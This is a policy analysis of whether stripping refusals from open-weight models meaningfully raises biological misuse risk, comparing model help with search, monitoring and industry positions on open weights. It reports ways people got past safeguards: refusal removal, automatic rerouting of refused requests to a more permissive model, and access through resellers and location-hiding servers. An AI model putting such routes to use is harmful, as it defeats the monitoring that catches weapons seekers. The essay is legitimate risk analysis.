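A model that answers more questions does not necessarily give more help to the person asking. In an example with invented figures, a released model complies with 5% of dangerous questions and answers 80% of those correctly. The measure of effective dangerous capability multiplies the two rates, giving a 0.04 chance of a correct answer. After refusal removal, the model complies with 95% of the questions at the same accuracy, and the chance rises to 0.76.

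Now suppose the user can also search the web and relies on whichever source is better. If a good textbook chapter covers the question, search might have a 0.70 chance of giving a correct answer, and the modification raises the user's chance to 0.76, a gain of 0.06. If the answer is scattered across dozens of specialist papers, search might have only a 0.10 chance, and the same modification raises the user's chance to 0.76, a gain of 0.66, which is 11 times as large.

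People often use the model and a search engine together, which changes the result. The next table compares three kinds of user, on the assumption that the model and the search engine make unrelated mistakes. When the model refuses, the user relies on search alone.

| How the person uses the two sources | Gain when search gives 0.70 | Gain when search gives 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on whichever is better overall | 0.06 | 0.66 |
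| Consults both and recognises a correct answer | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Consults both and guesses when they disagree | 0.05 | 0.32 |

A discerning user gains more than 0.06 even when search is good. Search fails on 30 of every 100 questions, and refusal removal raises the model's accuracy on those 30 from 4% to 76%, which adds about 22 correct answers. That figure depends on the model's mistakes being unrelated to the search engine's. If both fail on the same hard questions, the gain drops towards 0.06.

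When search is poor, a user who can't recognise a correct answer gains only about half as much as one who can. After refusal removal, the model also gives 19 wrong answers in every 100, most of which it would have withheld before, and this user sometimes follows them.

The gain shrinks again when people have to act on the answer. If one in ten people with the right answer can carry out the task in a laboratory, a gain of 0.66 in correct answers becomes about 0.07 in completed tasks, and a gain of 0.06 becomes 0.006. A real project has many steps, and a person may need to succeed at all of them. The example also ignores time. A model that gives in a minute the same answer as a library doesn't change the chance of success in this calculation, but the time saved may affect whether somebody persists.

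### Search, textbooks and other models

Good evidence supports the view that uncensored models add little. Language models learn mostly from other people's writing, much of it public, so a determined reader could in principle find the same facts. The laboratory trial found no clear benefit from language models over the internet alone, and neither did Zhang and colleagues on the virology problem for which everyone had the key paper.

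Other models are also an alternative source. If people can already download a capable uncensored model, another of the same quality adds almost nothing for them, however large its safety gap. A model's refusals may not prevent anyone from getting an answer if a comparable model will give it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such case, a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. When Claude refused a sensitive biology request, the platform automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model, so users didn't have to find another model themselves. The platform's developers wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it doesn't report how good the other model's answers were.

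The usual reply is that, besides finding information, a model can assemble facts from several sources, explain them at the user's level and correct the user's mistakes. For example, if a cyclist's chain keeps slipping, a repair manual might list ten possible causes, and a search engine might find a hundred pages about each. A model can prompt the cyclist to describe when the chain slips, rule out most of the causes and explain why the last repair didn't work. The cyclist gets to the relevant facts much sooner, even if all of them are in the manual.

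The computer-based biology tasks support this reply because search alone was clearly a worse source for novices. Tech Against Terrorism's comparison with an automated search also supports it, but less strongly.

Trained scientists seem to value the help too. Anthropic describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous animal virus. This person worked at a credible institution and presumably had access to the scientific literature. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judges that these two models provided mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and estimates that a more capable model would have helped much more.

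That estimate is Anthropic's own, and nobody outside the company has checked it. If it is right, blocking reduced the help this researcher received, because the available substitutes were weaker. The platform's users had a substitute ready, and if it was as good as Claude, blocking did little to limit the help they could get. A refusal protects most when the blocked model is much more capable than anything else the user can access.

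The two sides disagree mainly about what stops people. If the main difficulty is finding and understanding information, a model that does not refuse can remove much of it. Better explanations help less if the main difficulty is handling cells, obtaining materials and noticing contamination, and search may then be nearly as good. Many real projects involve both difficulties, so neither study of novices can represent a whole project.

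### Private use and what monitoring catches

An uncensored model could raise the risk of misuse even if search were just as informative, because the person using it may go unnoticed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people seek help with a biological weapon from a monitored service, which notices 20 of them and alerts the authorities. If the same 100 people instead use an equally helpful model on their own computers, the service notices none of them, so 20 more people go undetected even though nobody has learned anything extra. The second premise of the argument therefore fails here too, even when the four conditions are not met.

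The privacy comes from running the model at home, and removing refusals only makes the private model usable for requests it would have declined. This is a real change for a model that refuses often, but the released version of a model like GLM-5.2 already offers much of the same private help.

CBS News contrasts open-weight models with Anthropic's closed model, Claude. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic says it banned the users' accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

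The platform for life scientists came to light in May 2026 because a classifier blocked one request for help with a grant application. Reviewers were concerned about the proposed virus research and the military institute where it would take place, so they investigated and found the platform behind the request. They banned the associated accounts and shared their findings with other AI companies and government authorities. If the request had gone to a model running on a private computer, no developer could have traced it this way.

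Monitoring has clear limits. The platform's operator regained access within days and soon used accounts under new identities. In two other cases, the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these researchers were studying new venoms and toxins. In three of the five cases, users gained access through resellers or similar hidden routes, or through servers that hid their location. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish and sells a closed model, so its account is not an independent measure of how well monitoring works.

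Anthropic's total number of bans is even less informative about biology. The company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for violations of any of its policies, including its terms of service and its limits on where people may use Claude. The figure shows that Anthropic can act against accounts on a very large scale, but it doesn't measure how many of those people were seeking biological help or how many others escaped notice.

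Restricting open-weight models could also make misuse harder to see. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that if governments restrict access without providing a supervised alternative, people will move to informal channels, foreign providers and private machines. Hardly anyone could then audit activity that can be partly audited now. He proposes building safeguards into the computing hardware instead.

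Some of Anthropic's evidence fits this argument, since the hidden platforms existed to evade the company's regional limits. But Gomes's own evidence concerns smuggled computer chips and employees who use AI tools their employers have banned. People planning an attack behave differently from people who want help with ordinary work, and they have a reason to seek privacy whatever the rules are. Gomes also accepts that open weights both help poorer countries run their own AI and let users remove a model's safeguards.

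How much the privacy of an uncensored model matters also depends on the alternative. A printed textbook leaves no record of who read which page, while a search engine or a monitored chatbot may keep one. Someone who could get everything from a library therefore gains little secrecy from the model. The gain is larger for someone who needs a long series of explanations, each adapted to the last failure, because previously they could get these only from another person or an online service, and either might have raised the alarm.

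### The industry letter of July 2026

People can support open weights without claiming that refusal removal is harmless. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, had been signed by more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August. The signatories included Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and EleutherAI, one of the groups behind *Deep Ignorance*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the campaign followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the leading US ones.

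The signatories argue that open weights let universities, start-ups and public bodies use advanced AI without training their own models, keep markets competitive and prevent customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and has little ability to trace or reverse modified versions. They still think prohibition would be the wrong response.

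Their safety argument comes from cybersecurity. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and outside researchers can find and fix faults in models they can inspect. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. The break-in at Hugging Face gives this some support, since the company used GLM-5.2 in its defence. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls the general claim overstated. According to The Next Web, he told reporters that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

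The letter never mentions biology, and the cybersecurity argument applies only partly to it. A software company can find a flaw and send every customer a fix within days. Defence against a new virus may require a vaccine, factories to make it and people willing to take it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this comparison in a reply the company published a few days after the letter. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years at best.

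That worry assumes a model far more helpful than any tested in the laboratory trial, and Amodei says testing should settle such questions. The company he runs competes with open-weight models, but he is closer to the signatories than the public argument suggested. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also says that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

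The signatories and Amodei disagree mainly about when to act. The signatories want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory tests for biological and other risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Waiting for demonstrated harm works better when a developer can withdraw the product afterwards, and the signatories accept that released weights can't be withdrawn. But overly strict tests would delay useful models over risks that never materialise.

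Pre-release tests of open-weight models would also have to include a version without refusals, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. The Next Web reports that a new voluntary US framework for reviewing advanced models didn't yet cover open ones.

Refusals hinder defenders in biology too, which strengthens the signatories' case. Anthropic restricts a wide range of dual-use biology questions in Claude Fable 5 because it can no longer be certain that its models would give little help to a skilled attacker. A vaccine researcher who runs into those restrictions loses useful help, and an uncensored open-weight model could supply some of it. Removing refusals gives that researcher the same gain in correct answers as it gives an attacker with the same skills and sources.

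### Why the same removal matters more in a better model

Dombrowski and colleagues found that refusal removal exposes more knowledge in a larger model. However, a user may gain nothing until the model gives correct answers more often than search does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that search gives a user a correct answer half the time, and that after refusal removal a model answers 95% of the user's questions. If 30% of its answers are right, the user gets a correct answer about 29% of the time, which is worse than search. At 50% accuracy, the model is still slightly worse than search. At 80%, it gives correct answers 76% of the time, a gain of 26 percentage points over search, and at 95% the gain is 40 points.

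Removing refusals can add almost nothing to what a user can do with several generations of models, then begin to matter once a model becomes more useful than the user's other sources. A finding that uncensored models were no better than search would apply only to the models, questions and people studied. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor models and act as they improve.

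Open-weight models have improved quickly since then. By November 2025 they trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, and the gap had been shrinking, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Anthropic says its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, but that it can't say the same of its current models. If open-weight models stay about as far behind, their developers will face the same uncertainty.

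Better models can also make the other conditions easier to meet. A model that explains more clearly, prompts users to describe what went wrong and interprets photographs of failed experiments could help people who could not have used an older model's answers. This is a reasonable expectation rather than a finding. In the computer-based study, novices often scored lower than the models did on their own, so users may not benefit from all of a model's improvement.

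The alternatives also improve, which reduces the gain from removing a model's refusals. Search engines now use language models, and each capable uncensored model that people share becomes another alternative to the next one. Removing refusals should therefore add the most when a model is clearly ahead of everything else a person can use freely, and add less as other models catch up.

A more capable model also need not have more hazardous knowledge if developers filter its training text. The same update describes filtering as a more robust protection against misuse of open-weight models, but says that technical safeguards for such models are still immature.
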